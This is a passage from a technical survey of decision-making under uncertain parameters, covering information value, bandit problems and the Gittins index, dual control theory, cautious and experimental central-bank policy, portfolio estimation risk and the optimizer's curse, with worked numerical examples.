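Ronald Howard's *Information Value Theory* (1966) calculated the value of resolving each uncertainty by imagining a clairvoyant who could reveal the unknown quantity. A bidding problem of the kind he analysed shows that the value of learning two quantities together can differ from the sum of their separate values. A company's cost for a contract is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and the lowest rival bid anywhere between 0 and 2. Without further information, the company should bid 1.25, which wins with probability 0.375 and gives an expected profit of 0.281. Learning its own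 cost first would raise the expected profit by only 0.010, because the bid would change little. Learning the rival bid would raise it by 0.281. Learning both would raise it by 0.302, slightly more than the sum of the separate gains, because a company that knows the rival bid and its own cost can turn down contracts that would lose money.

### An untried option

Suppose a decision-maker chooses between two options in every round. The familiar option always pays 0.5. The untried option pays either 1 or 0, and its probability of paying 1 is equally likely to be 0.7 or 0.2, so its expected payoff is 0.45.

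The certainty-equivalent policy compares 0.45 with 0.5 and chooses the familiar option. That choice produces no data about the untried option, so the comparison is the same in every later round. The cautious policy makes the same choices because the expected payoff depends only on the mean success probability. Any difference between these two policies and the Bayes-optimal policy therefore comes from learning alone.

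Bayes' rule gives the following beliefs.

| Results so far | Probability that the success rate is 0.7 | Expected payoff of the next trial |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.500 | 0.450 |
| One success | 0.778 | 0.589 |
| One failure | 0.273 | 0.336 |
| Two successes | 0.925 | 0.662 |
| One of each | 0.568 | 0.484 |
| Two failures | 0.123 | 0.262 |

With two rounds, trying the new option first gives 0.45 in the first round. A success, which has probability 0.45, leads her to use it again and expect 0.589. After a failure she returns to the familiar option and gets 0.5. The total is

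0.45 + 0.45 × 0.589 + 0.55 × 0.5 = 0.99,

against 1.00 from the familiar option in both rounds. The trial costs 0.05 in the first round and its result is worth 0.04 in the second, so she should not try it.

With three rounds, she has two left after the trial. After a failure, she takes the familiar option twice and gets 1. After a success, she tries the new option again. If it succeeds a second time, she uses it in the last round and expects 0.662. If it fails, the expected payoff of another trial is 0.484, so she takes the familiar 0.5. Her expected payoff over those two rounds is

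0.589 + 0.589 × 0.662 + 0.411 × 0.5 = 1.184,

and the total for all three is

0.45 + 0.45 × 1.184 + 0.55 × 1 = 1.533,

against 1.500 for the familiar option. The trial still costs 0.05, but its result is now worth 0.083.

The gain of 0.033 is an average over two cases. If the success rate is 0.7, this plan yields 1.938 on average, which is 0.438 more than the familiar option. If it is 0.2, the plan yields 1.128 on average, which is 0.372 less. The certainty-equivalent policy yields 1.500 in either case.

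The advantage grows with the number of rounds.

| Rounds | Familiar option throughout | Best plan that starts with a trial | Difference per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.450 | −0.050 |
| 2 | 1.000 | 0.990 | −0.005 |
| 3 | 1.500 | 1.533 | 0.011 |
| 4 | 2.000 | 2.083 | 0.021 |
| 5 | 2.500 | 2.636 | 0.027 |

The number of remaining rounds also affects her choice. After one success and one failure, she returns to the familiar option if only one round is left. If two are left, her belief about the new option is the same, but she tries it again because doing so gives an expected total of 1.037, compared with 1.000 for returning to the familiar option.

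A decision-maker who knew the success rate from the start would average 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.6 per round, so no policy can beat the familiar option's average of 0.5 by more than 0.1. The Bayes-optimal policy approaches that limit as the number of rounds grows, because it does at least as well as simpler plans that approach it. For example, over 100 rounds she could try the new option ten times and keep it only if it succeeds at least five times. That plan gives an expected total of 57.6, an advantage of 0.076 per round. With 1,000 rounds, 20 trials and a threshold of nine successes, the expected total is 595, compared with 500 for the certainty-equivalent policy, an advantage of 0.095 per round.

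Experimenting can be valuable even when a single observation is not. Suppose the familiar option yields 0.6. One success would raise the untried option's expected payoff only to 0.589, so a single free trial could not change a later choice and has an EVSI of zero. Two free trials before that choice are worth 0.017, because two successes would raise the expected payoff to 0.662. A planner who looks only one observation ahead would conclude that there was nothing to gain and stop.

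### The Gittins index

Problems with several uncertain options are called bandit problems, after slot machines. The belief state has to include the record of every option, so the number of possible belief states grows quickly with the number of options. For up to 100 trials in total, there are 5,151 possible combinations of successes and failures with one untried option and about 3 × 10²² with ten.

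In 1979 John Gittins published a unified account of a method that avoids the joint calculation. The method assigns each option a number, now called its Gittins index, which depends only on that option's record. In every round, the decision-maker chooses the option with the highest index. Gittins applied the method to job scheduling, sequential clinical trials and some search problems.

The index is the highest sure payment per round at which the option is still worth trying, provided that she may switch to the sure payment whenever she likes. An equivalent definition considers every rule for when to give up on the option and takes the highest attainable value of

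expected discounted reward before giving up / expected discounted number of rounds before giving up.

Discounting multiplies the payoff in each successive round by a further factor β, which is less than 1. For the untried option above, with β = 0.9, a good rule is to give up as soon as failures outnumber successes. A random-walk calculation shows that she then plays for 6.55 discounted rounds if the success rate is 0.7 and for 1.50 if it is 0.2. Since the two cases are equally likely, the ratio is

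(0.7 × 6.55 + 0.2 × 1.50)/(6.55 + 1.50) = 0.607.

The best possible rule sometimes continues a little longer after many trials, but this leaves the index at 0.607 to three decimals.

| Discount factor β | Index of the untried option |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.450 |
| 0.5 | 0.495 |
| 0.9 | 0.607 |
| 0.99 | 0.686 |

The expected payoff of the next trial is 0.45 in every row. The rest of the index comes from being able to keep the option if it turns out well and drop it otherwise. She would still choose the familiar option, with its payoff of 0.5, if β were 0.5, but at β = 0.9 she would try the new option even if the familiar payoff were 0.6.

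The index rule is optimal under fairly strict conditions. The decision-maker plays one option per round, and, as *Multi-Armed Bandits, Gittins Index, and Its Calculation* (2014) explains, the options she does not play must stay in their current state. The options must also be independent, so that trying one reveals nothing about the others, and the problem must continue indefinitely with a constant discount factor. *Gittins Allocation Indices* notes that the method applies only to expected discounted reward, and that published tables give the index by number of trials and successes for some discount factors.

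Two options without any uncertainty show why these conditions matter. Option X pays 0 the first time she plays it, 10 the second time and nothing afterwards. Option Y pays 6 once and then nothing. Playing Y first gives 6 + 10β², and playing X twice first gives 10β + 6β². The first total is higher exactly when

6 > 10β/(1 + β),

and these are the indices of Y and X. Since the right-hand side is always below 5, she should start with Y. X stays frozen meanwhile, so she postpones the 10 by one round but does not lose it.

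If there are only two rounds and no discounting, a rule that compares such averages still starts with Y, because Y's first payment is 6 and X averages 5 over two rounds. She then has no time to play X twice and ends with a total of 6, whereas playing X both times would have given her 10. With a deadline, the choice between two options can depend on how they fit into the remaining time, which no number calculated for each option separately can represent.

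### Where exact computation stops

Few control problems meet these conditions. In the dosing example, every dose depends on the same unknown sensitivity, so trying one dose also changes the doctor's beliefs about all the others. The patient's condition may also change between decisions. In *Local Bandit Approximation for Optimal Learning Problems*, Duff and Barto describe optimal learning as intractable in general Markov decision processes, where actions affect the system's future state. They single out bandits as a subclass with relatively efficient solutions.

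Outside that subclass, the belief is the main obstacle. Counts of successes and failures are whole numbers, but a belief about a continuous parameter is usually continuous, so a table can only approximate it. The table also grows rapidly with the number of parameters, because a normal belief about n parameters consists of n means and n(n + 1)/2 variances and covariances. With 100 grid points for each of these numbers, the table needs 10⁴ entries for one parameter, 10¹⁰ for two and 10⁴⁰ for five. The table needs this many entries for each value of the physical state.

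Normal beliefs are still a favourable case. They remain normal when the unknown parameters enter the measurement linearly, the noise is normal and the controller observes everything else. Åström's 1975 survey lists this as one of the situations in which means and covariances are enough to describe the belief. If the controller cannot observe the state either, the measurement can contain the product of an unknown state and an unknown coefficient. The belief is then generally no longer normal, and a few numbers may not be enough to describe it.

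Åström wrote that this was why the intense interest in nonlinear stochastic control during the 1960s had ended in despair, and that the theory had had no practical applications. He thought that a problem of reasonable size with unknown parameters could not be solved even numerically. A year later, Bar-Shalom and Tse studied a problem with only two periods and one unknown gain. They already had a formula for the last action, but to find the best first action they still simulated 10,000 runs for each candidate.

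Much faster computers have made small problems easy, but they cannot handle a table that grows from 10⁴ to 10⁴⁰ entries. From the 1970s onwards, engineers therefore concentrated on approximate controllers and used the exact equation mainly as a guide to what those controllers should imitate.

### Whether an optimal policy exists

A separate difficulty is that the minimum in the Bellman equation may not exist. If large doses were free and harmless, the doctor could always reduce uncertainty further by choosing a larger one. The expected loss would fall towards a limit that no dose attains.

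Kiefer and Nyarko (1989) settled the question for the model y = θu + e, and for versions with several parameters, under assumptions that exclude such cases. According to *Dynamic Programming for A Linear-Gaussian Dual Control Problem* (Wang, Li and Hjalmarsson, 2026), Kiefer and Nyarko considered a discounted infinite horizon, a closed and bounded set of actions, and a bounded, continuous cost. They proved that the optimal cost satisfies the Bellman equation and varies continuously with the belief, and that a stationary optimal policy exists, meaning one whose action depends only on the current belief, not the date. That policy may never discover the true parameter, since it can be optimal to stop learning.

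Their proof uses a contraction argument. If two guesses at the optimal cost function differ by at most D, substituting each into the right-hand side of the Bellman equation gives results that differ by at most αD, where α is the discount factor. With α = 0.5, ten substitutions shrink this bound by a factor of about 1,000. Repeated substitution therefore converges to a single function, whatever the initial guess.

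The argument breaks down for the squared losses that control engineers normally use. These losses have no upper limit, so the largest difference between two guesses may be infinite. Wang, Li and Hjalmarsson solved this by measuring differences relative to a weight, which for one parameter is

v = 1 + m² + P.

Two guesses may then differ by any amount, provided the difference grows no faster than v. The contraction argument also requires that no action can increase the expected weight. Here the expected weight does not change, for the same reason that learning did not affect the cost-to-go m² + P in the analysis by Wang, Ju and Hjalmarsson.

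Using this weight, Wang, Li and Hjalmarsson proved that an optimal stationary policy exists and that the optimal cost is the only nonnegative solution of the Bellman equation that grows no faster than v. The set of possible actions may be unbounded, but the immediate cost must rise with the squared distance from a reference action, so arbitrarily large doses cannot have zero cost. If each step is computed exactly, the weighted error shrinks by at least the factor α per step. If the steps contain errors, the weighted error still converges to zero as long as the errors in the steps do too.

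The theorem does not apply directly to normal noise, however. In the original problem, the new estimate is m + √η w, where η is the reduction in variance and w is standard normal. Wang, Li and Hjalmarsson replaced w with a variable that has the same mean and variance but takes only countably many values. This turns the expectations into sums and avoids technical problems with averaging over a continuous range of outcomes. In their numerical example, w is −1 or 1 with equal probability. Starting from m = 0 and P = 1, an action of 1 then gives an estimate of −0.71 or 0.71, whereas normal noise could give any number.

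The replacement does not change the expected cost-to-go if that function is quadratic in m, because only the mean and variance of w then matter. For other functions it can make a large difference. For example, the average of w⁴ is 3 for a standard normal variable but 1 for the two-point version. Optimal costs in dual control are not generally quadratic in m, and Wang, Li and Hjalmarsson leave open how far the optimal costs and policies of the two models differ. They add that more general theorems by Feinberg and colleagues could in principle show that an optimal policy also exists with normal noise, although those theorems do not directly give the contraction or the uniqueness of the solution.

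Their example has the immediate cost (u − m)² + m² + 2P and a discount factor of 0.5. They computed the optimal policy on a grid of 9,801 beliefs with 401 possible actions at each. In the region they plotted, the computed action differs from the certainty-equivalent action, m, by more than 0.1 only where the estimate is close to zero and the variance is large. There, the certainty-equivalent action would be too small to reveal much about θ, so the optimal action is larger in magnitude.

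## Economic policy and investment with uncertain parameters, 1967 to 2026

Deliberate experimentation is pointless when a decision can't provide information that would improve later ones. A shop that stocks up for a single season has no later decision to improve, and a small investor sees the same share prices whatever she buys. But ignoring the error in an estimate can still lose them money. Economists studied this loss for decades before they could compute the additional gain from experimentation.

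### When to do less

In *Uncertainty and the effectiveness of policy*, Brainard (1967) considered a government that does not know exactly how strongly the economy will respond to its actions. If the error in the estimated response is unrelated to the other errors, the best action is the cautious one from the steering problem, which is smaller than the certainty-equivalent action.

The same reasoning favours using several instruments for one target. Suppose a government wants to raise output by 1 and has two instruments. A unit of either raises output by 1 on average, with a variance of 1, and the two errors are independent. A certainty-equivalent government would be indifferent between using one and using both. A cautious government with one instrument would use half a unit and expect a loss of 0.50. With both, it would use a third of a unit of each and expect a loss of 0.33.

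Correlated errors can reverse the advice to do less. Wieland (1998), in *Monetary Policy and Uncertainty about the Natural Unemployment Rate*, gives an example in which inflation changes from year to year according to

change in inflation = a − bu + e,

where u is the unemployment rate and e is a random shock. On average, inflation is steady when u = a/b, which economists call the natural rate of unemployment. The central bank estimates that a = 3 and b = 0.5, so its estimate of the natural rate is 6 percent. Inflation is one percentage point above target. A certainty-equivalent bank that cares only about inflation raises unemployment to 8 percent and expects to be back on target within a year.

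The bank estimated a and b from the same data, so their errors are correlated. A fitted line is most reliable near the average of the data, which here is an unemployment rate of 5.6 percent, and less reliable further away. If v is the variance of the slope estimate, the cautious bank minimizes

b²(u − 8)² + v(u − 5.6)²,

leaving out a constant. The b² term is the squared amount by which the bank expects to miss its target, and the v term is the extra uncertainty about inflation. The solution is a weighted average of 8 and 5.6, with weights b² = 0.25 and v = 0.16, which is 7.06 percent.

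Wieland reports that the certainty-equivalent bank raises the real interest rate by 4 percentage points, and the cautious bank raises it by 1.9 points less. Uncertainty about the slope accounts for 1.6 points of that difference and the low historical average for 0.3. Under the cautious policy, inflation returns to target over about four years. Wieland connects this result with the advice of Alan Blinder, a former vice-chairman of the Federal Reserve Board, who told central banks to calculate the change that seems right "and then do less".

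If past unemployment had averaged 9 percent, however, the same formula would give 8.4 percent, and the cautious bank would act more strongly than the certainty-equivalent one. The cautious bank stays closer to conditions it has already experienced, and in this case past unemployment is higher than the level the certainty-equivalent bank would choose.

### Stocking for uncertain demand

In Brainard's problem the unknown parameter multiplies the action, but estimation error can matter even when the parameter does not. Suppose a shopkeeper must choose her stock for a season and accepts a 5 percent chance of running out. Demand is normally distributed with variance 1 around an unknown mean. Her estimate of the mean is m, and her uncertainty about it also has variance 1.

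If she treats m as exact, she stocks m + 1.645, the 95th percentile of a normal distribution with mean m and variance 1. But demand can differ from m either because the season is unusual or because m is wrong, so the variance of demand around m is 2. Her stock is only 1.645/√2 = 1.16 standard deviations above m, and she runs out 12 percent of the time. To run out only 5 percent of the time, she needs to stock m + 1.645√2 = m + 2.326. Allowing for uncertainty about m therefore makes her stock more, whereas allowing for uncertainty usually makes Brainard's government do less.

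A 5 percent target is optimal if each missing unit costs 19 times as much as each surplus one. If each surplus unit costs 1, the certainty-equivalent shopkeeper expects a total cost of 2.06 but pays 3.36 on average. She would average 2.92 with the correct stock, so treating m as exact raises her average cost by 15 percent.

This loss shrinks quickly as data accumulate. If she estimates the mean from ten past seasons, the variance of her estimate is 0.1 and the certainty-equivalent stock runs out 5.8 percent of the time. With 100 seasons, it runs out 5.1 percent of the time.

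### Estimation risk in portfolios

An investor who chooses among many assets needs far more data. In the standard theory, she weighs the expected return on her portfolio against its variance. To find the best portfolio, she has to estimate each asset's expected return and all the variances and covariances from past returns. Roger Klein and Vijay Bawa showed in 1976 that the uncertainty in these estimates, called "estimation risk", changes which portfolio is optimal.

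Kan and Zhou (2005), in *Optimal Portfolio Choice with Parameter Uncertainty*, derived exact formulas for its cost when returns are normal and independent over time. They measure performance by the portfolio's expected return above the riskless rate, minus γ/2 times its variance, where γ expresses how much the investor dislikes risk. She values the portfolio as much as a sure extra return of that size. If she knew all the parameters, she could achieve S²/(2γ), where S is the highest attainable ratio of expected extra return to standard deviation, known as the Sharpe ratio. Having to estimate only the expected returns of N assets from T periods reduces this by

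N/(2γT).

As a result, she would do better to hold no risky assets at all whenever N/T is greater than S².

For example, with ten assets, ten years of monthly data, a monthly Sharpe ratio of 0.2 and γ = 3, Kan and Zhou's formulas give the following average results for the certainty-equivalent portfolio.

| What the investor has to estimate | Performance per month |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.67% |
| Variances and covariances only | 0.57% |
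| Expected returns only | −0.72% |
| Both | −1.32% |

When the investor estimates both the expected returns and the covariances, her portfolio is as bad for her as a sure loss of 1.32 percent a month. The loss from estimating both is greater than the sum of the losses from estimating each alone, because errors in the covariances magnify the effect of errors in the expected returns. With 30 years of data, the portfolio is as good for her as a sure gain of 0.13 percent a month, and even a century of data raises this to only 0.52 percent.

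Averaging over the parameters helps by an amount that depends on the prior. Kan and Zhou compare the certainty-equivalent portfolio with a Bayesian one based on a diffuse prior, meant to express almost no initial knowledge. They prove that the Bayesian portfolio performs better on average, whatever the true parameters are. In the example, it reduces all risky positions by 11 percent, and performance improves only from −1.32 to −0.91 percent. An investor who knew that the Sharpe ratio was 0.2 would hold about 26 percent of the certainty-equivalent positions and achieve 0.20 percent. The diffuse prior shrinks the positions too little because it puts much of its weight on Sharpe ratios far higher than any real market offers.

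Kan and Zhou also found a rule that outperforms the Bayesian one for every value of the parameters. This is possible because a diffuse prior has infinite total weight, so it is not a probability distribution and the usual guarantee for Bayes-optimal policies does not apply. In simulations, they did better still by adding a third component, the portfolio with the lowest estimated variance. This addition would be useless if the parameters were known, but when they are estimated it diversifies the estimation error, much as a second policy instrument does for Brainard's government.

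### The optimizer's curse

A decision-maker who chooses the option with the highest estimated value tends to have overestimated it. James Smith and Robert Winkler named this the optimizer's curse in 2006. In their simplest example, three alternatives are all worth exactly zero, and each estimate is unbiased, with an independent, normally distributed error that has a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so the chosen alternative is worth 0.85 less than its estimate on average.

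The disappointment is smaller when the alternatives differ more in true value, because the errors then less often determine which one is chosen. With two alternatives and the same errors, the expected disappointment is 0.56 if their true values are equal, 0.44 if they differ by 1, and 0.06 if they differ by 3. In *Correction to: "The Optimizer's Curse"*, Smith and Winkler (2007) replaced their table's figures for alternatives with different true values after a simulation error, but the pattern remained.

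A choice can disappoint even when nothing better was available, as when all three alternatives are worth zero. Choosing a worse alternative becomes likely when the estimates differ in accuracy. Suppose the decision-maker's prior for each of two projects is normal with mean 0 and variance 1. Project A has an estimate of 2 with an error variance of 1, and project B has an estimate of 3 with an error variance of 4. The posterior means are 2/(1 + 1) = 1.0 for A and 3/(1 + 4) = 0.6 for B. A certainty-equivalent decision-maker chooses B because its estimate is higher, but A is better on average.

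The prior can also come from the estimates themselves. In a hierarchical Bayesian analysis, the decision-maker treats the projects' true values as draws from a common distribution and estimates that distribution from the whole set of projects. *The optimizer's curse* (2026) notes that Smith and Winkler used this approach, and that a separate article on decision trees did so a year later.

The same problem is larger in portfolio selection, because the investor puts the most money into the assets with the most favourable estimates. In the example with ten assets, she estimates on average that the certainty-equivalent portfolio is worth 2.28 percent a month, but its average performance is −1.32 percent.

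### Fitting the decision directly

Planners can also deal with estimation error by choosing a decision rule based on the losses it produces, without first looking for the most accurate parameters. Kan, Wang and Zhou do this for investors who hold no riskless asset, combining two estimated portfolios in the proportions that minimize the expected loss from estimation. Lassance, Martín-Utrera and Simaan also account for how much a portfolio's performance varies with the sample of past returns. Their portfolios outperform those that ignore either this variation or parameter uncertainty.

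In the stocking problem, estimating first can still be better. Suppose the shopkeeper has records of demand from 100 seasons but knows neither the mean nor the variance. She can fit a normal distribution and stock its 95th percentile, or she can choose the stock that would have cost least in those 100 seasons, which is roughly the 95th percentile of the recorded demands. If demand is normal, her costs are about 1.2 percent above the minimum with the first method and about 2.2 percent above it with the second. The first does better because it uses all 100 records, while the second depends mainly on the few highest.

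The result changes if demand is not normal. If it follows an exponential distribution, which has a long upper tail, the shopkeeper who fits a normal distribution runs out of stock 7.1 percent of the time even with unlimited data, and her costs stay 2.3 percent above the minimum. The direct method approaches the correct stock as data accumulate.

Adam Elmachtoub, Henry Lam and colleagues proved a general version of this comparison in 2023. With enough data, estimating first gives lower losses than fitting the decision directly if the assumed family of distributions includes the true one, and higher losses if it does not.

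### How much a central bank should experiment

A central bank sets its interest rate repeatedly, so it has a reason to value the information its actions produce. In Wieland's example, the bank starts with a slope variance of 0.16. If it raises unemployment to 8 percent, as the certainty-equivalent policy requires, one year of data reduces that variance to 0.09. With the cautious increase to 7.06 percent, the variance falls only to 0.12. The certainty-equivalent policy has a higher expected loss this year, 2.12 against 1.76, but leaves the bank better informed next year.

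Wieland computed the Bayes-optimal policy for a similar bank by dynamic programming. To keep the problem manageable, he assumed that the natural rate is constant and that the bank cares only about inflation. He considered four degrees of uncertainty, with slope estimates ranging from 2.5 to 1.5 times their standard errors.

The Bayes-optimal bank always reacts more strongly to inflation than the cautious bank, but in most cases less strongly than the certainty-equivalent bank. Brainard's advice to do less therefore usually holds, although the optimal reduction is smaller than a one-period calculation gives.

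The exceptions occur when uncertainty is high and inflation is close to target. The certainty-equivalent and cautious banks then hardly move unemployment, so they learn little about the slope. The Bayes-optimal bank moves it further than either because it expects to need the slope to counteract future shocks. Under extreme uncertainty, it moves unemployment away from the estimated natural rate even when inflation is almost exactly on target. When inflation is far from target, even the cautious response is large enough to be informative, so the Bayes-optimal bank has less reason to go beyond it. It also experiments less if it gives less weight to the future.

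The optimal policy also depends on which parameter the bank is uncertain about. Tesfaselassie, Schaling and Eijffinger (2006), in *Learning About the Term Structure and Optimal Rules for Inflation Targeting*, studied a bank that knows the effect of its instrument but not how persistent economic conditions are. For small and moderate deviations from target, the optimal policy is generally more aggressive than the cautious one. For large deviations, it is less aggressive than both the cautious and the certainty-equivalent policies.

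### What experimenting is worth

A large change in policy may reduce losses only slightly. In *Benefits from U.S. Monetary Policy Experimentation*, Cogley, Colacito and Sargent (2005) calculated the reduction in losses for a policymaker in the early 1960s deciding between two theories of inflation. In a model they associate with Paul Samuelson and Robert Solow, planned inflation lowers unemployment, while in one they associate with Robert Lucas, only unexpected inflation does, so planned inflation is useless. Both models fit American data from 1948 to 1963 about equally well, but they imply very different policies.

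The study compares the Bayes-optimal policy with what economists call "anticipated utility", a policy that updates the probabilities of the two models every quarter but plans as if they will never change again. Anticipated utility differs from the cautious policy only in planning beyond the current period.

Experimentation lowered the policymaker's total loss by at most 0.000025. The total was never below 0.005, so the reduction was no more than half a percent. The largest reduction is equivalent to eliminating a deviation of 0.05 percentage points in the unemployment rate in every quarter.

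Experimentation made more difference to the speed of learning. Cogley and colleagues counted the quarters until the policymaker's probabilities were within 0.01 of the truth. When the policymaker started with even odds and unemployment was at its natural rate, the median was 39 quarters with experimentation and 45 without if the Samuelson–Solow model was true, and 87 and 93 if the Lucas model was true. Across all the cases they examined, experimentation shortened the median wait by about two years, or 10 percent.

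A policymaker who thinks the Samuelson–Solow model may be right already raises inflation when unemployment is high and lowers it when unemployment is low. These changes, together with random shocks, show whether inflation affects unemployment, so deliberate experiments add little. When Cogley and colleagues raised the weight on inflation in the loss from 0.1 to 1, the non-experimenting policymaker varied inflation less and learned less by accident, so experimentation became considerably more valuable. At a weight of 16, experimentation had very little value because using inflation to learn added too much to the loss.

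Svensson and Williams (2007), in *Bayesian and Adaptive Optimal Policy under Model Uncertainty*, separated the value of learning from the value of experimenting. In their simplest model, the deviation from target, x, changes according to

x′ = x + Bi + e,

where i is the policy instrument and e has variance 1. The effect B is either −1.5 or −0.5 and has a 2 percent chance of switching in each period. At even odds the average of B is −1, so the certainty-equivalent action is i = x. Allowing for the variance of B reduces it to 0.8x.

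When x = 1, raising the action from 0.8 to 1.4 widens the gap between the two predictions for x′ from 0.8 to 1.4 standard deviations of the noise. A bank that guesses the likelier value of B after one observation is then right 76 percent of the time instead of 66 percent. With a loss of x²/2 per period, the larger action also adds 0.225 to the next period's expected loss.

Svensson and Williams compared three banks: one that never updates its probabilities, one that updates them but ignores future learning when it plans, and a Bayes-optimal one. Total losses ranged from 10 to 25, depending on the starting point. The Bayes-optimal bank's loss was 0.5 to 3 lower than the first bank's but at most 0.8 lower than the second's, so most of the benefit came from passive learning, which is updating without experimenting.

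They then varied the model's parameters one at a time. The gains from both learning and experimentation grew when the two possible effects were further apart, when the effect switched less often, and when deviations from target lasted longer. The gain from experimentation became noticeable only near the extremes. In some states the Bayes-optimal bank changed its action substantially but gained little.

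In both studies, the policy that came close to the Bayes-optimal one allowed for uncertainty in choosing its actions and left out only the value of future learning. The results therefore do not show that the certainty-equivalent policy is almost as good as the Bayes-optimal one.

Wieland (1999), in *Monetary Policy, Parameter Uncertainty and Optimal Learning*, simulated a central bank facing the kind of uncertainty that followed German reunification. If the bank learned passively, keeping learning separate from control, money growth and inflation could remain too high for a long time, as they did in Germany. The optimal policy made this bias less likely and stabilized the economy significantly better.

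### When the public learns too

An individual decision-maker can ignore unhelpful information, but a central bank cannot stop households and firms from also learning and changing their behaviour. In *Optimal Monetary Policy Under Uncertainty*, Svensson and Williams (2008) studied models in which inflation depends partly on people's expectations of it, and in which the bank and the public have the same information and update their beliefs together.

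In one example from Svensson and Williams, neither the central bank nor the public knows whether a unit of extra output raises inflation by 0.05 or 0.25. Learning increases the bank's total loss, which is between 20 and 28, by 0.3 to 0.7. Svensson and Williams suggest this is because the public's expectations become more volatile, which makes inflation harder to stabilize. Under the Bayes-optimal policy, the bank acts less aggressively to slow learning, but this reduces the loss by only about 0.02 compared with passive learning.

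According to Tesfaselassie and colleagues, Ellison and Valla reached a similar conclusion in 2001. They found that an active policy may produce useful information but also makes inflation expectations more volatile, which gives the central bank a strategic reason for caution.

### Objections to experimenting on an economy

Blinder rejected experimenting on a real economy just to improve statistical estimates. Lucas thought that large social experiments were "best admired at a distance" and that economists should establish that a policy's components are reliable before trying it on their neighbours. Cogley and colleagues, who quote both, suggest that such objections may reflect doubts that the policymaker's list of models includes the correct one, or that she can give sensible probabilities to the models on it.

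They add that many experiments would do worse than not experimenting, and that the best experiment is extremely difficult to find when there are more models or unknown coefficients. A policymaker who experiments without being able to solve the full problem could therefore increase her losses.

The experiments in these models are less drastic than Blinder's and Lucas's objections might suggest. In the model of Cogley and colleagues, the policymaker stimulates the economy somewhat more when unemployment is high, which is when stimulus would be most useful if it works. The calculated benefits of experimentation are small. Svensson and Williams argue that if this finding holds up, central banks have little need to face the ethical problems of experimenting deliberately.

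That conclusion depends on the size of the models. Cogley and colleagues consider only two models, whose coefficients the policymaker knows exactly, and acknowledge that broader doubts would make learning much harder. More uncertainty could make good experiments more valuable, but it would also make them harder to design. Svensson and Williams call their finding preliminary and say it needs testing in more realistic models.

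## Approximate dual controllers and self-tuning regulators, 1971 to 2026

In the 1970s researchers developed two practical substitutes for solving the exact Bellman equation. Approximate dual controllers replace the cost-to-go with a computable approximation that still includes some of the benefit of learning. Self-tuning regulators estimate the unknown parameters and then choose the control as if the estimates were correct, without accounting for that benefit.

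### Splitting the cost into three terms

Tse, Bar-Shalom and Meier published an approximate dual controller in 1973, and Bar-Shalom and Tse explained it in 1976 in terms of caution and probing. The controller evaluates one candidate action at a time:

1. Using its current estimates, it predicts the state to which the action will lead.
2. From there it plans the remaining actions by certainty equivalence, assuming no further noise. This gives a nominal path.
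3. Near that path it approximates the cost by a quadratic function, which allows for noise, for errors in the estimates and for the corrections it will make after later observations. This simplified problem has an explicit solution.
4. It adds up the costs and repeats the calculation for other candidates until a numerical search finds the cheapest.

The resulting cost has three parts. The deterministic part is the cost of the action and of the nominal path. The caution part comes from the uncertainty when the controller acts and from later noise. The action cannot remove either, but it affects how much they add to the cost. The probing part comes from the uncertainty that will remain after each future observation, and the action can reduce that uncertainty.

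For two periods of the steering problem y = θu + e, with no penalty on effort, the method gives an explicit formula. Leaving out the noise, the approximate total is

(mu − y∗)² + Pu² + (y∗²/m²) × P/(1 + Pu²),

with the deterministic, caution and probing parts in that order. The probing part is the loss from a certainty-equivalent second action, calculated with the new variance but the old estimate. With m = P = y∗ = 1, the parts are as follows.

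| First action u | Deterministic | Caution | Probing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.80 | 1.30 |
| 0.7 | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.67 | 1.25 |
| 1 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.50 |

The approximate total is lowest at u = 0.66, between the cautious action of 0.5 and the certainty-equivalent action of 1, but the exact optimum is about 0.52. With the best second action, the true expected total is 0.99 after a first action of 0.5, 1.02 after 0.66 and 1.42 after 1. The approximate dual controller therefore does slightly worse here than the cautious controller, which ignores learning. The approximation ignores the fact that a cautious second action would limit the loss from any remaining uncertainty, so it overestimates how much learning can reduce the total.

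### The 1976 simulations

Bar-Shalom and Tse used a two-period test problem, x′ = ax + bu + c + v, in which only the gain b was unknown. For each first action, they did 10,000 runs, each time drawing the true gain from the prior and choosing the second action with the cautious formula. The results for certainty equivalence therefore include only the harm done by its first action.

This table shows four of their seven cases. The policy in the third column allows for uncertainty about the gain, but plans both periods as if that uncertainty would never change.

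| Case | Certainty equivalence | Caution without probing | Approximate dual control | Optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I: high cost of effort | 18.16 | 17.24 | 17.35 | 17.23 |
| II: lower cost of effort | 17.18 | 12.53 | 12.65 | 12.50 |
| IV: as II, but the gain's prior mean is zero | 24.10 | 24.10 | 18.70 | 17.60 |
| VII: the first period's state has no cost | 0.656 | 0.633 | 0.681 | 0.605 |

In case II, certainty equivalence has a loss 37 percent above the optimum because its first action is 5.30, more than twice the optimal 2.46. Caution removes almost all of this excess, leaving little for probing to improve.

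In case IV, the certainty-equivalent and cautious controllers both choose a first action of zero, learn nothing about the gain, and choose zero again in the second period. Their cost is also 37 percent above the optimum, but this time the whole loss comes from not probing. The approximate dual controller chooses a first action of 2.40, larger than the optimal 1.67, and its cost is 6 percent above the optimum.

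Case VII is less favourable to the method. Because the first state is not penalized, a strong first action is an experiment with little penalty, and the optimal one is 0.85. The certainty-equivalent controller chooses 0.34, while the approximate dual controller chooses only 0.08 and so performs worse. Bar-Shalom and Tse concluded that none of the approximate algorithms was superior to the others. Their own algorithm was practical for problems of modest size. A 20-period problem with three state variables and six unknown parameters took about 45 seconds on a Univac 1108 computer.

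### When learning favours waiting

A controller that takes learning into account can act less strongly than one that ignores it. MacRae (1972), in *Linear Decision with Experimentation*, used a simpler approximation that keeps the estimates fixed during planning and reduces only their variances, according to the information each planned action should provide. In one example with four periods and a prior variance of 0.5 for the gain, the first action is 5.82 under certainty equivalence, 3.58 under the cautious policy, and 3.06 under MacRae's learning policy.

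This is because the controller will have more information later even if it does not experiment, so it can postpone some of the work. With 16 periods, the cautious action rises to 3.99, while the learning policy still chooses 3.08. When the prior variance is 2 instead of 0.5, the order reverses in the four-period problem, with the cautious action at 1.53 and the learning policy's at 1.76.

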